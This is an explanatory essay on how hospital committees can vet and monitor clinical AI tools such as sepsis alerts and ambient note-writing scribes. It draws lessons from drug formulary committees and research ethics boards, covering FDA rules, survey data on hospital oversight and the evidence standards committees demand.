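# How hospital committees should vet and monitor AI: lessons from drug formulary committees and research ethics boards

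## What formulary committees, ethics boards and AI committees do

A hospital AI committee is a group of staff who decide which artificial intelligence tools their colleagues may use on patients, and under what conditions. Such committees are recent. James A. Haley Veterans' Hospital in Tampa, Florida, approved its committee's charter in July 2021. *Establishing a Hospital Artificial Intelligence Committee to Improve Patient Care* (2022), written by staff there, presents the committee as a model for other hospitals across the country.

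Two older bodies do similar work. A formulary committee, or pharmacy and therapeutics committee, decides which drugs a hospital stocks (the formulary) and who may prescribe them. An institutional review board (IRB), called a research ethics committee in many countries, decides which research on human subjects may start. Researchers have studied both for decades, and a hospital setting up an AI committee can learn from that work if the bodies are alike enough for the lessons to hold. The bodies differ considerably in who can overrule them and in what happens to someone who ignores them.

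*ASHP Guidelines on the Pharmacy and Therapeutics Committee and the Formulary System* (Ciccarello, Leber and colleagues, 2021), issued by the professional society for American hospital pharmacists, traces formularies to military drug lists used as early as the Revolutionary War. Formularies became more widespread in the 1950s. In 1965 Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, made having a formulary a condition for paying hospitals, and the accrediting body now called the Joint Commission began to require an active pharmacy and therapeutics committee. Most formularies were still little more than lists of the drugs the pharmacy stocked. Evidence that a well-designed formulary had clinical and economic value came only in the 1980s.

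The requirement for IRBs dates from the National Research Act, which Congress passed in 1974 after the exposure of the Tuskegee study. In that study, the US Public Health Service followed hundreds of African American men, some of them with syphilis. Penicillin was the standard treatment by 1943, but the men with syphilis were not offered it until after a press report in 1972. The Act required institutions applying for federal health research money to set up a board to review the risks to subjects, according to GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by Congress's audit office.

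### A drug request

Formulary committees belong to the medical staff, the organised body of clinicians who practise at a hospital, and get their authority from the medical staff's bylaws. Ciccarello and colleagues list doctors, other prescribers, pharmacists, nurses and administrators as possible voting members.

The *UCSF Pharmacy & Therapeutics Committee Charter* sets out how clinicians request drugs at UCSF Health, the hospital system of the University of California, San Francisco. Any clinician there may request a drug, but a drug company's representative may not. The clinician fills in a request form, names someone to present the case, and submits everything at least two weeks before the monthly meeting. The chair and secretary may decline to put the request forward, for instance because the clinical evidence is too thin or the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal regulator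 of drugs and medical devices, has not approved the product.

If the drug is still under consideration, the committee members receive a written review of it. Ciccarello and colleagues want this review to follow a standard format, tie each statement to evidence and label opinion as opinion. At UCSF, the hospital's Executive Medical Board appoints the committee's 15 voting members for two-year terms. They discuss the drug at an 85-minute lunchtime meeting that also covers other business, then vote electronically over at least three days. A motion needs five votes, a third of the committee, to pass.

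A committee can approve a drug in several ways. It may have the pharmacy stock the drug, or order it only when someone prescribes it. It may also restrict the drug to certain prescribers, diagnoses or parts of the hospital. Ciccarello and colleagues give the examples of chemotherapy that only oncologists may order and muscle-paralysing drugs that stay in operating rooms and critical care. If the committee rejects the drug, it becomes "non-formulary", but the cardiologist can still apply to use it for a particular patient who needs it, perhaps because of an allergy to the listed alternative. The guidelines treat this exception route as a necessary part of the system and a source of information, since repeated exceptions for the same drug may be a reason to review it again.

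Formally, the UCSF committee makes recommendations to the Executive Medical Board. In practice, the hospital's dispensing and ordering systems lead doctors to mostly comply with the committee's charter, even if they have never read it. UCSF loads only formulary drugs into its automated dispensing cabinets and includes only formulary drugs in its standard order sets, the ready-made groups of orders that doctors choose from in the electronic record.

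The committee also typically carries out a medication-use evaluation six to twelve months after listing a drug. This is a structured check of how clinicians are prescribing the drug, what results patients have had and whether the costs match the forecast. The pharmacists' guidelines recommend the same interval, along with a written procedure for both adding drugs to the list and removing them.

### A research protocol

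Federal regulations set many of the rules that a charter would otherwise set for an IRB. The two main sets of regulations are the FDA's, for research on the products it regulates, and the Common Rule, which the health department and 19 other federal departments and agencies follow. A board must have at least five members of varied backgrounds. The Energy Department's version of the Common Rule, in FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 10. Energy § 10.745.107 IRB membership* (2025), also requires at least one member with no tie to the institution and bars members from reviewing projects in which they have a conflicting interest. The board may invite outside experts, who advise but do not vote.

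An investigator who wants to test an unapproved drug sends the board a detailed study plan, called a protocol, and related documents. The level of review varies by study. An anonymous survey may be exempt from review. A single experienced member may review a study with no more than minimal risk, meaning the risk people face in daily life or at a routine check-up. The full board reviews trials of investigational drugs.

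An ethics board must be satisfied that the study minimises risk, that the investigator will choose participants fairly and not simply because they are easy to reach, and that participants will know enough to consent or decline. The FDA's rule in the eCFR (the government's online code of regulations) requires a majority of members to be present, including at least one whose main concerns are non-scientific, and approval by a majority of those present. The board may approve the study, require changes first, or disapprove it. It must notify the investigator and the institution of its decision in writing, under the Defense Department's copy of the Common Rule, printed by GPO (2014).

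After an ethics board approves a trial like this one, the investigator must keep the board informed, and the board must re-examine the study at least once a year while it runs, a process called continuing review. The board can suspend or end its approval, and the rules require a report when it does.

IRB decisions have legal force. An investigator whose study needs IRB approval generally cannot begin without it, whereas a cardiologist can ask for an exception if the formulary committee refuses a drug. The FDA and the health department's Office for Human Research Protections together oversee about 2,300 IRBs, though they inspect relatively few. The board does not have to belong to the hospital where the research takes place. GAO found that independent boards, which are not affiliated with an organisation that conducts or sponsors research, reviewed 48% of investigational drug research in 2021,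 up from 25% in 2012.

### What the AI tools do, and how to measure them

Many of the tools that reach an AI committee are of two kinds. The first is predictive models, which give a patient a risk score or put the patient in a class. A sepsis alert is the standard example. Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment matters. The tool calculates a score from data already in the electronic record, such as heart rate, temperature and laboratory results, and updates it as new data arrive. When the score crosses a threshold, a nurse or doctor gets a warning.

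Generative models produce text or other content. Hospitals most often use them in note-writing tools, which vendors call ambient scribes or ambient documentation. These tools record the conversation between clinician and patient and draft the clinical note from it. The clinician is supposed to correct the draft before signing it.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is a common measure of how well a predictive model ranks patients. It is the chance that the model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. How useful the model's alerts are depends more on positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct.

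In a hypothetical ward of 1,000 patients, 60 develop sepsis. The alert fires for 200 patients, 40 of whom develop sepsis, so its positive predictive value is 20%. On another ward, only 10 in 1,000 patients develop sepsis. If the alert still catches two thirds of sepsis cases and raises false alarms at the same rate among other patients, its AUROC can stay the same, but its positive predictive value falls to about 4%, and nurses will answer about 25 false alarms for each true one.

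Calibration is how closely predicted risks match the rates at which events occur. If a model is well calibrated, about ten of every 100 patients given a 10% risk will have the event. A fault that halved every patient's score would not change the ranking of patients, so the AUROC would stay the same, but the predicted risks would be badly wrong. Drift is a change in performance over time caused by changes in patients, practice, data or software, and it can happen even if no one edits the model.

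AUROC, positive predictive value and calibration are poorly suited to a note-writing tool because they evaluate scores or alerts, and the tool produces text. Someone has to read the drafts to find what the tool left out, got wrong or made up.

### An AI proposal

Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, reviews AI through a Clinical Intelligence Committee. Under the *Clinical Intelligence Committee Charter*, a tool's sponsors should seek the committee's endorsement before they ask the IT department for resources or put the tool into clinical or operational use. Nine departments or units vote. Five are informatics or technology groups (physician, nursing, pathology and radiology informatics, and the IT department), and the others are the chief medical office, innovation, ethics and quality. Pharmacy and research have seats without votes, and lawyers and compliance staff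 attend as guests. The membership list has no seat for someone from outside the institution, though an IRB must include such a member.

A proposal for a new sepsis alert would go first to the co-chairs. They meet the requester to confirm the need, check that the hospital does not already own something similar, find out whether an existing vendor sells one, and make sure that clean data exist for testing it. They then present their findings to the members, who either endorse the proposal or defer it. Endorsement requires a unanimous vote of the voting members present, with at least six of the nine units represented, so one voting member can hold up a tool. UCSF requires only five votes out of 15 for a drug, and an IRB requires a simple majority.

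For a new tool, the committee also decides whether staff should build it and run a six-month silent trial, in which the tool produces scores on live data but no clinician sees them. The committee then decides whether the tool is fit for clinical use. Formulary committees and ethics boards have no close counterpart to this step, because a drug can't be tested in patients without giving it to them.

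The charter sets no date for rechecking a tool in use and no procedure for withdrawing an endorsement. It lets the committee "endorse" or "defer" a tool, but not refuse it outright. The IT department looks to the committee before it commits staff and money, and the committee reports to an IT management committee when a decision needs extra funding. The AI committee's power therefore comes from the hospital's control of its own computing resources, whereas a formulary committee's power comes from the medical staff bylaws and an IRB's from federal law.

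UC Davis Health asks whether a proposal fits the organisation's strategy before it asks whether the tool is safe, accurate, fair and backed by evidence. If its committee turns a request down, the requester receives a document explaining the concerns and can take the matter to a higher committee. An approved model may need another review if it gains new features or is used in a different workflow or for a different group of patients. At UCI Health, in Orange County, California, vendors must fill in a long questionnaire on privacy, transparency and bias before the committee sees their product, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Who gets to say, ‘yes,’ to AI at UCI Health?*; the chief medical officer, the chief nursing executive and legal counsel then give their views. The Tampa committee has seven subcommittees, including one for 3D printing.

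UCSF, whose drug committee is described above, has one AI committee for tools from vendors, its own researchers and its health system staff (UCSF, 2024). Tools developed by the health system go through a first consultation, testing on past data, and a pilot or randomised trial, followed by monitoring. This is a fuller life cycle than Michigan's charter sets out. There is no national template for deciding which approach is right, although the Joint Commission launched a certification for hospitals' use of AI in June 2026 (HIT Consultant, 2026).

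### How many hospitals have such a committee

The most detailed national figures on oversight come from an annual survey that the American Hospital Association sends to hospital chief executives, asking that the person who knows most about the hospital's information technology complete it. ONC, the federal office for health information technology, published the 2024 results in September 2025 as *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI*. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI through their electronic health record, up from 66% in 2023. Use was much more common among hospitals that belonged to a multi-hospital system (86%) than among independent ones (37%).

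Of the hospitals that used predictive models, 66% named a specific committee or task force for these models as accountable for evaluating them. Many also named department heads (60%), a more general committee such as the one for clinical decision support (56%) or a senior executive (55%). Since 74% named more than one body, an AI committee usually shares the job; 3% named none. The survey had no question about whether these committees had the power to refuse a tool.

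Four in five of the hospitals using predictive AI had models from the company that supplies their electronic record. Michigan's committee gets its leverage from controlling IT staff and money. That leverage is strong over a tool the hospital must build or connect, but probably weaker over one that comes with the record system and takes little work to switch on.

The survey also asked what share of its models each hospital had evaluated on its own data. ONC's figures for 2024 are these:

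| Type of check | Any models | All or most models | "Don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 79% | 58% | 18% |

The first column is reassuring, but the second is much less so, because the model used in a patient's care may not be the hospital's best-tested one. The first and third columns together leave only about 3 to 5% of hospitals reporting that they had put no model through the check. Almost all the respondents who did not report an evaluation did not know whether there had been one, even though their hospitals considered them the best-informed people. Independent hospitals were again behind, with 41% having checked all or most of their models for accuracy, compared with 76% of hospitals in systems.

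Hospitals reported all of this themselves, and only 51% of those in the survey's scope responded. ONC weighted the answers to adjust for differences such as size, ownership and region, but weighting cannot correct for hospitals being more likely to respond when they have something good to report. The answers also don't show what an evaluation involved, so a single accuracy test before launch counts the same as a yearly audit.

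The percentages also depend on which hospitals are counted. In *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) used the same survey but included hospitals whose predictive models ran outside the electronic health record. Of this larger group, 66% had checked most or all of their models for accuracy, 53% had checked them for bias, and 53% had checked them after launch. Forty-seven percent did all three checks for most or all of their models, and a third did none of them that widely.

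Everson and colleagues found that 31.5% of hospitals had generative AI in their electronic record in 2024, and another 24.7% planned to add it within a year. Among these two groups, hospitals that did all three checks on most of their predictive models were 12 percentage points less likely to be using generative AI already than hospitals that did only one. The hospitals that did more checks seem to have waited, but a one-time survey cannot establish that caution was the reason.

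In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) analysed the 2025 round of the survey, which had a 55% response rate. By then 81% of hospitals used AI of some kind, 77% used generative AI and 73% used note-writing tools. The 77% figure overstates the growth in generative AI because it also counts tools outside the health record, which the earlier figure did not. On the older definition, use nearly doubled in a year, from 31.5% to 61%.

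Predictive AI use was 69% in the same survey. Richwine and colleagues counted "don't know" answers as not using AI, while ONC excluded them, so the difference from ONC's 71% does not show a decline.

Their paper has no figures on evaluation or on committees. In a 2026 industry survey, 93% of health systems were deploying AI, but fewer than half had a dedicated data environment in which to test it, according to a trade-press article, *CCM and KLAS Research Report* (Pennic, 2026). The federal figures on who evaluates hospital AI, and how thoroughly, date from 2024 and cover predictive models. Note-writing tools reached most hospitals after that.

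## Whether AI tools can be reviewed like drugs or research

The case for putting AI before a hospital committee is partly an argument from analogy: hospitals already review drugs and research this way, so they should review AI this way too. Eaneff, Obermeyer and Butte (2020), in *The Case for Algorithmic Stewardship for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Technologies*, proposed that health systems set up "algorithmic stewardship" programmes to make sure that AI tools are safe, effective and fair for diverse groups of patients. Their model was the antibiotic stewardship committee, which oversees how clinicians use antibiotics, including those the hospital already stocks. The proposal ran to two pages in JAMA, and so did the correspondence with Li and Wang (2021), in *Algorithmic Stewardship in Health Care*. That is little room to test an analogy, so it helps to write out what it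 assumes:

1. A regulator's clearance leaves open whether a product will help patients in this hospital.
2. A local committee can learn things that the regulator cannot.
3. The committee controls whether and how staff use the product.
4. The product stays the same after the committee approves it.

If the first premise is false, the committee repeats work the regulator has already done. If the second is false, the committee has nothing to add. If the third is false, its decisions have no effect, and if the fourth is false, its approval soon covers a product that no longer exists.

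### What the regulator leaves open

The FDA approves a drug for a stated use based on evidence from trials, but those trials may have compared the drug with a placebo or left out the frail patients common on hospital wards. The formulary committee still has to ask whether the drug is better than the ones already in the pharmacy, and for which patients. Premise 1 holds here, but the committee starts with a drug that has already worked in some patients.

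An ethics board, by contrast, decides whether a study's risks are acceptable given what researchers could learn from it. Investigational drugs are studied because nobody yet knows whether they work.

The gap between approval and performance in real use is wider for AI tools than for drugs. The FDA had authorised over 1,451 AI-enabled devices by the end of 2025, according to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026). Its review of 22 studies found inconsistencies between premarket approval and performance in real use. For example, some radiology systems did substantially worse in hospitals whose patients and data differed from those used in training. Because the studies had very different designs, committees can't use the review to estimate how often a cleared tool performs worse in use than expected.

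Many tools never go through the FDA at all. In 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act took some decision-support software out of the legal definition of a medical device. Under FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current guidance on that change, software for clinicians falls outside the definition only if it meets four criteria:

- It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern such as a heart tracing.
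- It works with medical information of the kind clinicians ordinarily discuss, such as a diagnosis or a single blood result.
- It supports a health professional's decision and does not replace or direct the professional's judgment.
- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, and so not rely mainly on the software.

A program that lists approved treatments for a patient's asthma can meet all four, but a sepsis alert can't. The FDA gives software that detects sepsis and alerts a clinician as an example of a device, because it produces a specific diagnostic output and supports an urgent decision. A nurse answering an alarm is unlikely to have time to study the reasoning behind it.

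Whether the FDA intends to oversee a program can depend on the time frame of its predictions. The agency does not intend to enforce device rules against a program that predicts future cardiovascular events from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test, provided it meets the other criteria. If the same program predicts an event in the next 24 hours, it is a device that the agency intends to oversee.

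The guidance is not binding. The FDA issued it on January 6, 2026 without asking for public comment, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls unusual for changes of this size. The FDA reissued it with a minor correction on January 29. The guidance describes categories of software, not individual products, so a committee can't infer from it that a particular vendor's sepsis alert has FDA clearance. The committee should ask the vendor for proof.

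There is no settled approach to regulating AI tools that hospitals build for themselves. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, has argued that Congress should write a separate framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use, according to *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* from RAPS, the professional society for regulatory specialists. He thinks these models should be neither regulated as commercial devices nor left unregulated.

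The regulatory status of generative tools is even less settled. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. The law firm Covington points out in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that the FDA's paper does not explain which generative functions are devices. The regulatory consultancy Innolitics considers whether a note-writing tool is a device in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), and its answer begins "Possibly not".

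The first premise therefore holds for AI, but it strains the analogy. At UCSF, the chair of the drug committee can refuse a request because the FDA has not approved the product. An AI committee with that rule would refuse many of the tools its clinicians want, perhaps including every note-writing tool. Without the rule, it will often be the first independent body to examine the product, which is a heavier job than a formulary committee has. Recommendations in a 2025 JAMA report would move some of that job back to the regulator. They include wider FDA oversight and better tools for measuring effectiveness in clinical settings, according to Stanford Law School's *JAMA Report Co-Authored by Stanford Professor Michelle Mello Calls for Stronger Oversight* (2025).

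### What a hospital can learn for itself

A formulary committee mostly reads the same published trials as everyone else. It knows some things the FDA doesn't, such as which antibiotics local bacteria resist and how its own doctors prescribe. But one hospital can rarely tell from its own patients whether a drug saves lives.

Local knowledge matters less for reviewing research than one might expect. Independent boards review much of the research on investigational drugs, though they lack a hospital board's knowledge of the investigators and the community.

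Premise 2 is strongest for AI. A predictive model's performance depends on the hospital's patients, how staff enter data and what nurses do when an alert fires. A regulator sees none of this for a particular hospital, but the hospital can test the model on past records or in a silent trial.

UC San Diego's *Response to the White House Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* describes a sepsis model that several health systems used and that performed poorly, apparently because one of its predictors was an order for intravenous antibiotics. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so a model like this can rank patients well in a test on past data without giving clinicians any new information. A test should look for this problem, which a hospital can detect by counting how many alerts come before the first antibiotic order.

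It could also read the list of predictors, if it has one. Since January 2025, federally certified record software has had to give its users 31 facts about any predictive tool it offers, including who built and funded it, what data it was trained on, how well it performs and how the developer will maintain it (Nonalgorithmic, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?*, 2026, a blog post). In October 2026 ONC, which runs the certification programme, abolished the requirement. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports the end of these "model cards" as one of the rule's main changes. Under ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the changes take effect 60 days after publication on October 28, except for some that start on January 1, 2027. Vendors may keep supplying the facts, but a committee that wants them will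 have to ask, preferably before the hospital signs a contract.

The main difficulty with reviewing AI tools like drugs or research is that small hospitals may have few people to do it. *AI Governance in Health Systems*, a Duke University white paper by Parker, Economou and Silcox, drew on a working group of six American health systems and interviews with others. Some of these systems had review teams of one to three people, who sometimes concentrated on the developer's own performance figures, privacy, legal compliance and whether the tool would work with the hospital's computers. They checked how tools performed locally through informal pilots or after launch.

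More staff would not solve the whole problem, because a small hospital also has few cases. Suppose it runs a sepsis alert silently for six months, during which 24 patients develop sepsis and the alert catches 16. The estimated catch rate is 67%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 47% to 82%, so the hospital cannot tell whether the alert catches half of cases or four in five. A large system with 600 cases and the same catch rate would have an interval of about 63% to 70%.

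In those six months, the small hospital can still count alerts per shift, check that laboratory results reach the model in the right units, and ask the nurses whether they could have responded to every alert. Almost any hospital can therefore find out whether a tool fits its work, even though only larger ones can measure accuracy well by themselves.

### Who controls use

Drugs are physical objects that the pharmacy keeps, which gives a formulary committee most of its practical power. Unless the committee restricts a stocked drug, however, doctors can still prescribe it for a condition the committee never considered. An IRB has legal authority, but it depends on investigators to submit their studies.

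An AI committee has less control, partly because a tool can arrive as a new feature of software the hospital already owns. Some of the health systems that Parker and colleagues studied had arranged for their purchasing and IT offices to identify incoming AI tools. This works when the hospital buys a tool, but the same systems found it hard to notice when a vendor added AI options to an existing product or significantly updated a tool already in use. They accepted that they missed some tools.

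The committee may also lack authority to make the final decision. Parker and colleagues found that some committees could veto a tool while others could only advise. In some health systems, whoever was paying for the tool decided, and in others senior executives did. Leaders who want a tool badly enough may adopt it against the committee's recommendation and ask the committee to help reduce the risks it identified. A formulary committee's vote may also be only a recommendation, as at UCSF, but the dispensing cabinets and order sets there are updated to match it.

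Staff can also build their own tools and bypass review, because they don't need a vendor, a budget or an IT project, the points at which hospitals usually exert control. *AI governance has to follow the work* (Josephson, 2026), a trade-press opinion piece, reports that a product manager at the software company Oracle described building an application in a day with AI's help. An employee who can do that may have a tool in use before the committee next meets.

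Of the four premises, this is the one I would trust least if it came from a hospital's organisation chart.

All six systems in the Duke working group had established AI programmes, so control over AI tools is probably weaker elsewhere. The first remedy is a central inventory of the tools in use. In September 2022 California's attorney general began writing to hospital chief executives to ask which commercial decision-making tools they were using. Parker and colleagues credit those letters with showing hospitals that they needed an inventory. Some systems have since registered, or considered registering, tools that were running before the committee existed.

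### Whether the product stays the same

A drug's active molecule stays the same for years, and its manufacturer needs FDA approval for major changes in how it makes the drug. The formulary committee therefore knows what the drug contains, even if prescribing habits and the evidence change.

Research protocols change often, so federal rules require investigators to get the IRB's approval before making a change, except where participants face an immediate hazard. An IRB can therefore approve a study even though its protocol may later change.

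The FDA lets manufacturers of AI devices get permission for future changes in advance. Under its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer describes the changes it plans, how it will develop, test and introduce them, and what effects they may have. The FDA reviews this plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new submission for each one. According to Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025), the plan must state whether updates are automatic or manual, and whether they go to all sites or only some. Changes outside the plan can require a new submission.

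A cleared sepsis alert can thus lawfully change without anyone at the hospital agreeing to the change or reading the manufacturer's plan for updates. If the manufacturer tunes the model separately for each site, one hospital's published results also become a less reliable guide for other hospitals. A committee can ask to see the plan before approving the tool, and ask for a contract that requires notice of each update.

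Many vendors of generative tools build on a foundation model, a general-purpose model that another firm trains and updates. Hall Render, a health-care law firm, warns in *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) that device makers may know little about how that model is trained, tested or updated. In its August paper, the FDA asks how manufacturers could detect and respond to such updates, through contracts or technical controls, as Covington reports. The agency also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a product reaches the market in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. If it did, hospitals would be using tools about which less was known at launch.

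None of this is policy yet. On its website, the FDA describes its paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* as a basis for discussion, not draft guidance. The paper drew more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

Premise 4 therefore fails for much of AI, even before any drift. There is still a case for a committee, but the failure changes which older practice is worth copying. The IRB's rule on amendments is a more useful model than a formulary listing because it ties approval to one version and requires someone to ask before moving to the next. Antibiotic stewardship, the comparison Eaneff and colleagues chose, also seems a better model than the formulary because it involves continuing supervision of use.

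### What exactly the committee approves

A formulary committee approves a drug, usually with an indication or restriction attached, and an IRB approves a protocol. An AI committee should specify more than "the sepsis model". It should review a particular version of the model, along with its settings, the data it reads, the patients it covers, and the workflow that sets out who sees the output and what they are supposed to do next.

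Ko (2026), a perspective article from a hospital in Taiwan, gives a similar list. For predictive models, it includes what the model predicts and how far ahead, the alert threshold and the burden of alerts. For generative models, it includes the limits of the task, version management, human checking and whether the tool may write to the record by itself. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the FDA is considering the same approach for generative devices, in which it would evaluate the final product as configured for use, not the foundation model alone.

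When a setting on an AI tool changes, the committee can ask which of the evidence it relied on no longer applies, and re-examine only that. A committee that meets once a month would never finish if it reviewed every altered setting as a new tool. Four cases test whether this partial review works.

In the hypothetical ward from the previous section, 60 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, and an alert fires for 200 patients, 40 of whom develop it. A second hypothetical ward uses the same model on similar patients but sets a lower threshold, so the alert fires for 400 patients, 51 of whom develop sepsis. The AUROC is the same in both wards, but the second ward catches 11 more cases and has 189 more false alarms, or about 17 for each extra case. Positive predictive value falls from 20% to 13%.

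These are two tools under the definition, and that seems right, much as doubling a drug's dose calls for another review of its side effects. The committee needs to review only the new threshold's effect on workload and care, because the evidence that the score ranks patients well still applies, while the evidence that nurses can cope with the alarms does not.

A vendor can replace the language model inside a note-writing tool without changing the name, the screen or the doctor's routine, so nobody on the ward may notice. This is rather like a drug company keeping a brand name but changing the active ingredient. Earlier findings about omissions and invented details no longer apply, because a different model now writes the notes. The privacy review may still stand if the recordings go to the same company on the same terms.

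To deal with this, the hospital can keep a set of test consultations, run them through both versions and have clinicians compare the drafts. In 2024 the consultancy Innolitics proposed a similar check to the FDA, a performance test repeated every night to detect whether a cloud provider has changed its model without warning. It also advises device makers to negotiate notice of changes and "version pinning", which keeps them on a fixed version of the model. A hospital could seek the same terms from its note-writing vendor. Without notice, the committee won't know that it has a new tool to review, so the definition is of little use.

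The definition fits least well when a clinician types a patient's symptoms into a public chatbot. No one has requested the tool or agreed on a workflow, the hospital has no settings to approve, and the provider can change the model at any time. The chatbot also has too many possible uses for a committee to review it as a single tool.

The committee can review rules for which of these services staff may use and for what, what information they may enter, and what they must verify. Josephson reports that the security chief at Surescripts, a health-data network, prefers specific directions like these to a general instruction to use AI responsibly. The hospital can also offer a chatbot under contract, which gives the committee a product, a vendor and perhaps a version to examine. Neither the rules nor the contract gives the committee the control that a pharmacy has over drugs.

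In the last case, a hospital wants to know whether its sepsis alert helps patients. It picks ten of its twenty wards at random, switches the alert on there, and compares deaths with those in the other ten. The AI committee can approve the alert, but the random allocation is not part of the tool, and the project may be research that needs IRB review.

The Common Rule defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge", whereas quality improvement aims to make care better in the hospital that does it. Randomising a rollout does not by itself make it research. A hospital that can't train twenty wards at once to use an AI alert might draw lots for a fair order, and use the results only to decide whether to keep the alert. If its staff also design the rollout to learn whether such alerts save lives in general, the rollout is research, even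 though it also improves local care. The federal Office for Human Research Protections has advised that intending to publish is not enough to turn quality improvement into research.

FDA rules cover investigations of whether a device is safe or effective, and the agency regards sepsis alerts as devices. A hospital testing an alert that the FDA hasn't authorised may therefore need an IRB's approval, even if the hospital calls the project quality improvement.

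The hospital could switch the alert on in all twenty wards without ethics review and learn very little, but it may need board review if it holds the alert back from half of them to find out whether it works. This is somewhat perverse, since patients have no more choice in the first case than in the second. This difference in treatment is a good argument for quick, proportionate review, which the Common Rule allows. A minimal-risk study need not go to the full board, and the board can waive consent if the study could not practicably go ahead otherwise. The inconsistency is a weaker argument for skipping the board, because investigators who want a clean result have a reason to keep the comparison running after one group of wards has started to do worse. The hospital should have its IRB office, not the rollout's sponsor, decide whether the project is research before it assigns any wards.

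## How much evidence formulary committees and IRBs demand

A committee needs to decide how much evidence, and of what quality, it requires before it approves something (the evidence threshold) and who must supply that evidence (the burden of proof). The party with the burden loses when there isn't enough evidence.

Suppose a formulary committee lists a new blood thinner only if it is at least as good as the one the hospital already stocks, and the only trial compared the new drug with a placebo. The trial can't show whether the drug meets that threshold. The committee will turn the drug down if the burden of proof lies with the doctor who asked for it, but list it if the burden lies with whoever objects, so two hospitals with the same threshold can end up with different formularies.

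Gaps like this are common. *A Prescription for Improving Drug Formulary Decision Making* (Schiff, Galanter and colleagues, 2012) says that a lack of good evidence constrains formulary committees more than a lack of time, and comparisons between drugs are especially scarce. Many requests therefore probably depend on who has the burden of proof, because the evidence threshold alone can't settle them.

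### A checklist of 48 questions

Schiff and colleagues had chaired or sat on several American formulary committees and found the discussions often subjective and incomplete. Over two years, the committee chairs of two public teaching hospitals worked with pharmacists, health economists and a former drug company sales representative to turn the questions that kept coming up into a checklist. Its 48 questions fall into six domains:

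| Domain | What the committee has to settle | One of the detailed questions |
|---|---|---|
| Need | Is there a compelling need for the drug? | Could a treatment other than a drug do instead? |
| Efficacy | Does the evidence support the claims? | Do any studies conflict with the favourable ones? |
| Safety | What could go wrong? | Could staff confuse the drug's name with another? |
| Misuse | Would doctors overuse it? | Are patient groups with industry funding lobbying for it? |
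| Cost | Can the hospital justify the price? | Might the price rise once patients have switched? |
| Decision process | Is the information good enough to decide on? | Did it come from a sales representative or an independent reviewer? |

In its main trial, a hypothetical new diabetes pill lowered haemoglobin A1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over recent months, by 1.0 percentage point more than placebo. A pill already in the pharmacy lowered it by 0.9 points more than placebo in a similar trial. The new pill's marginal benefit, meaning its improvement over existing treatment, is therefore about 0.1 points.

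Haemoglobin A1c is also a surrogate outcome, a measurement that stands in for something patients care about, such as avoiding a stroke. Researchers use surrogates because they change within months, while strokes take years to accumulate. But a drug can improve the measurement without helping the patient. Members using the checklist have to work out how much of the claimed benefit is based on surrogates, and whether the manufacturer designed any of the rating scales in its own favour.

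The trial enrolled people under 70 with healthy kidneys, but most of this hospital's diabetic patients are older and many have kidney disease. The result may still apply to them, but the trial has not shown this. The checklist's efficacy section has a question on whether the trials included patients like the hospital's own.

The pill also causes weight loss, and the company advertises it heavily. A doctor may request it for 50 patients with diabetes and find that 500 people want it. No efficacy trial can rule this out, so the committee has to look at what happened when the hospital listed similar drugs. A drug with good trial results can therefore still need a restriction on who may prescribe it.

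The committee can also defer its decision for nine months, until a larger trial that counts strokes finishes. Waiting does little harm if the existing pills work well and doctors can request an exception for a patient who needs the new one, but much more if patients have no other treatment.

Schiff and colleagues don't expect a committee to work through all 48 questions in a meeting. A pharmacist could answer many of them beforehand in the written review. They also see some value in the questions nobody can answer, because these show members where evidence is lacking.

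### Why the burden falls on the requester

Under the checklist, a drug stays off the formulary until someone makes the case for it. The alternative is to list every licensed drug unless there is a reason not to. Schiff and colleagues argue that a hospital should not expose patients to a new drug's poorly understood risks, or pay extra for it, without evidence that it is safer, more effective or better in some other way. They also see the formulary as a counterweight to advertising, patient demand and the limited time doctors have to check a company's claims.

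Schiff and colleagues anticipate the objection that this is biased against new drugs and the companies that make them. The committee may have accepted an old drug on weaker evidence than it now demands for a new competitor. They reply that developers already have an ethical and legal duty to show that their products are safe and effective, so the committee is asking for evidence they should have anyway.

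That reply works better against a manufacturer than against the clinician who usually makes the request, though some requesters have ties to the manufacturer. A pediatrician who wants a drug that companies have tested only in adults cannot run the missing trial. For such a drug, the exception route or a restricted listing seems fairer than a flat refusal, and either lets the committee acknowledge that the evidence is missing.

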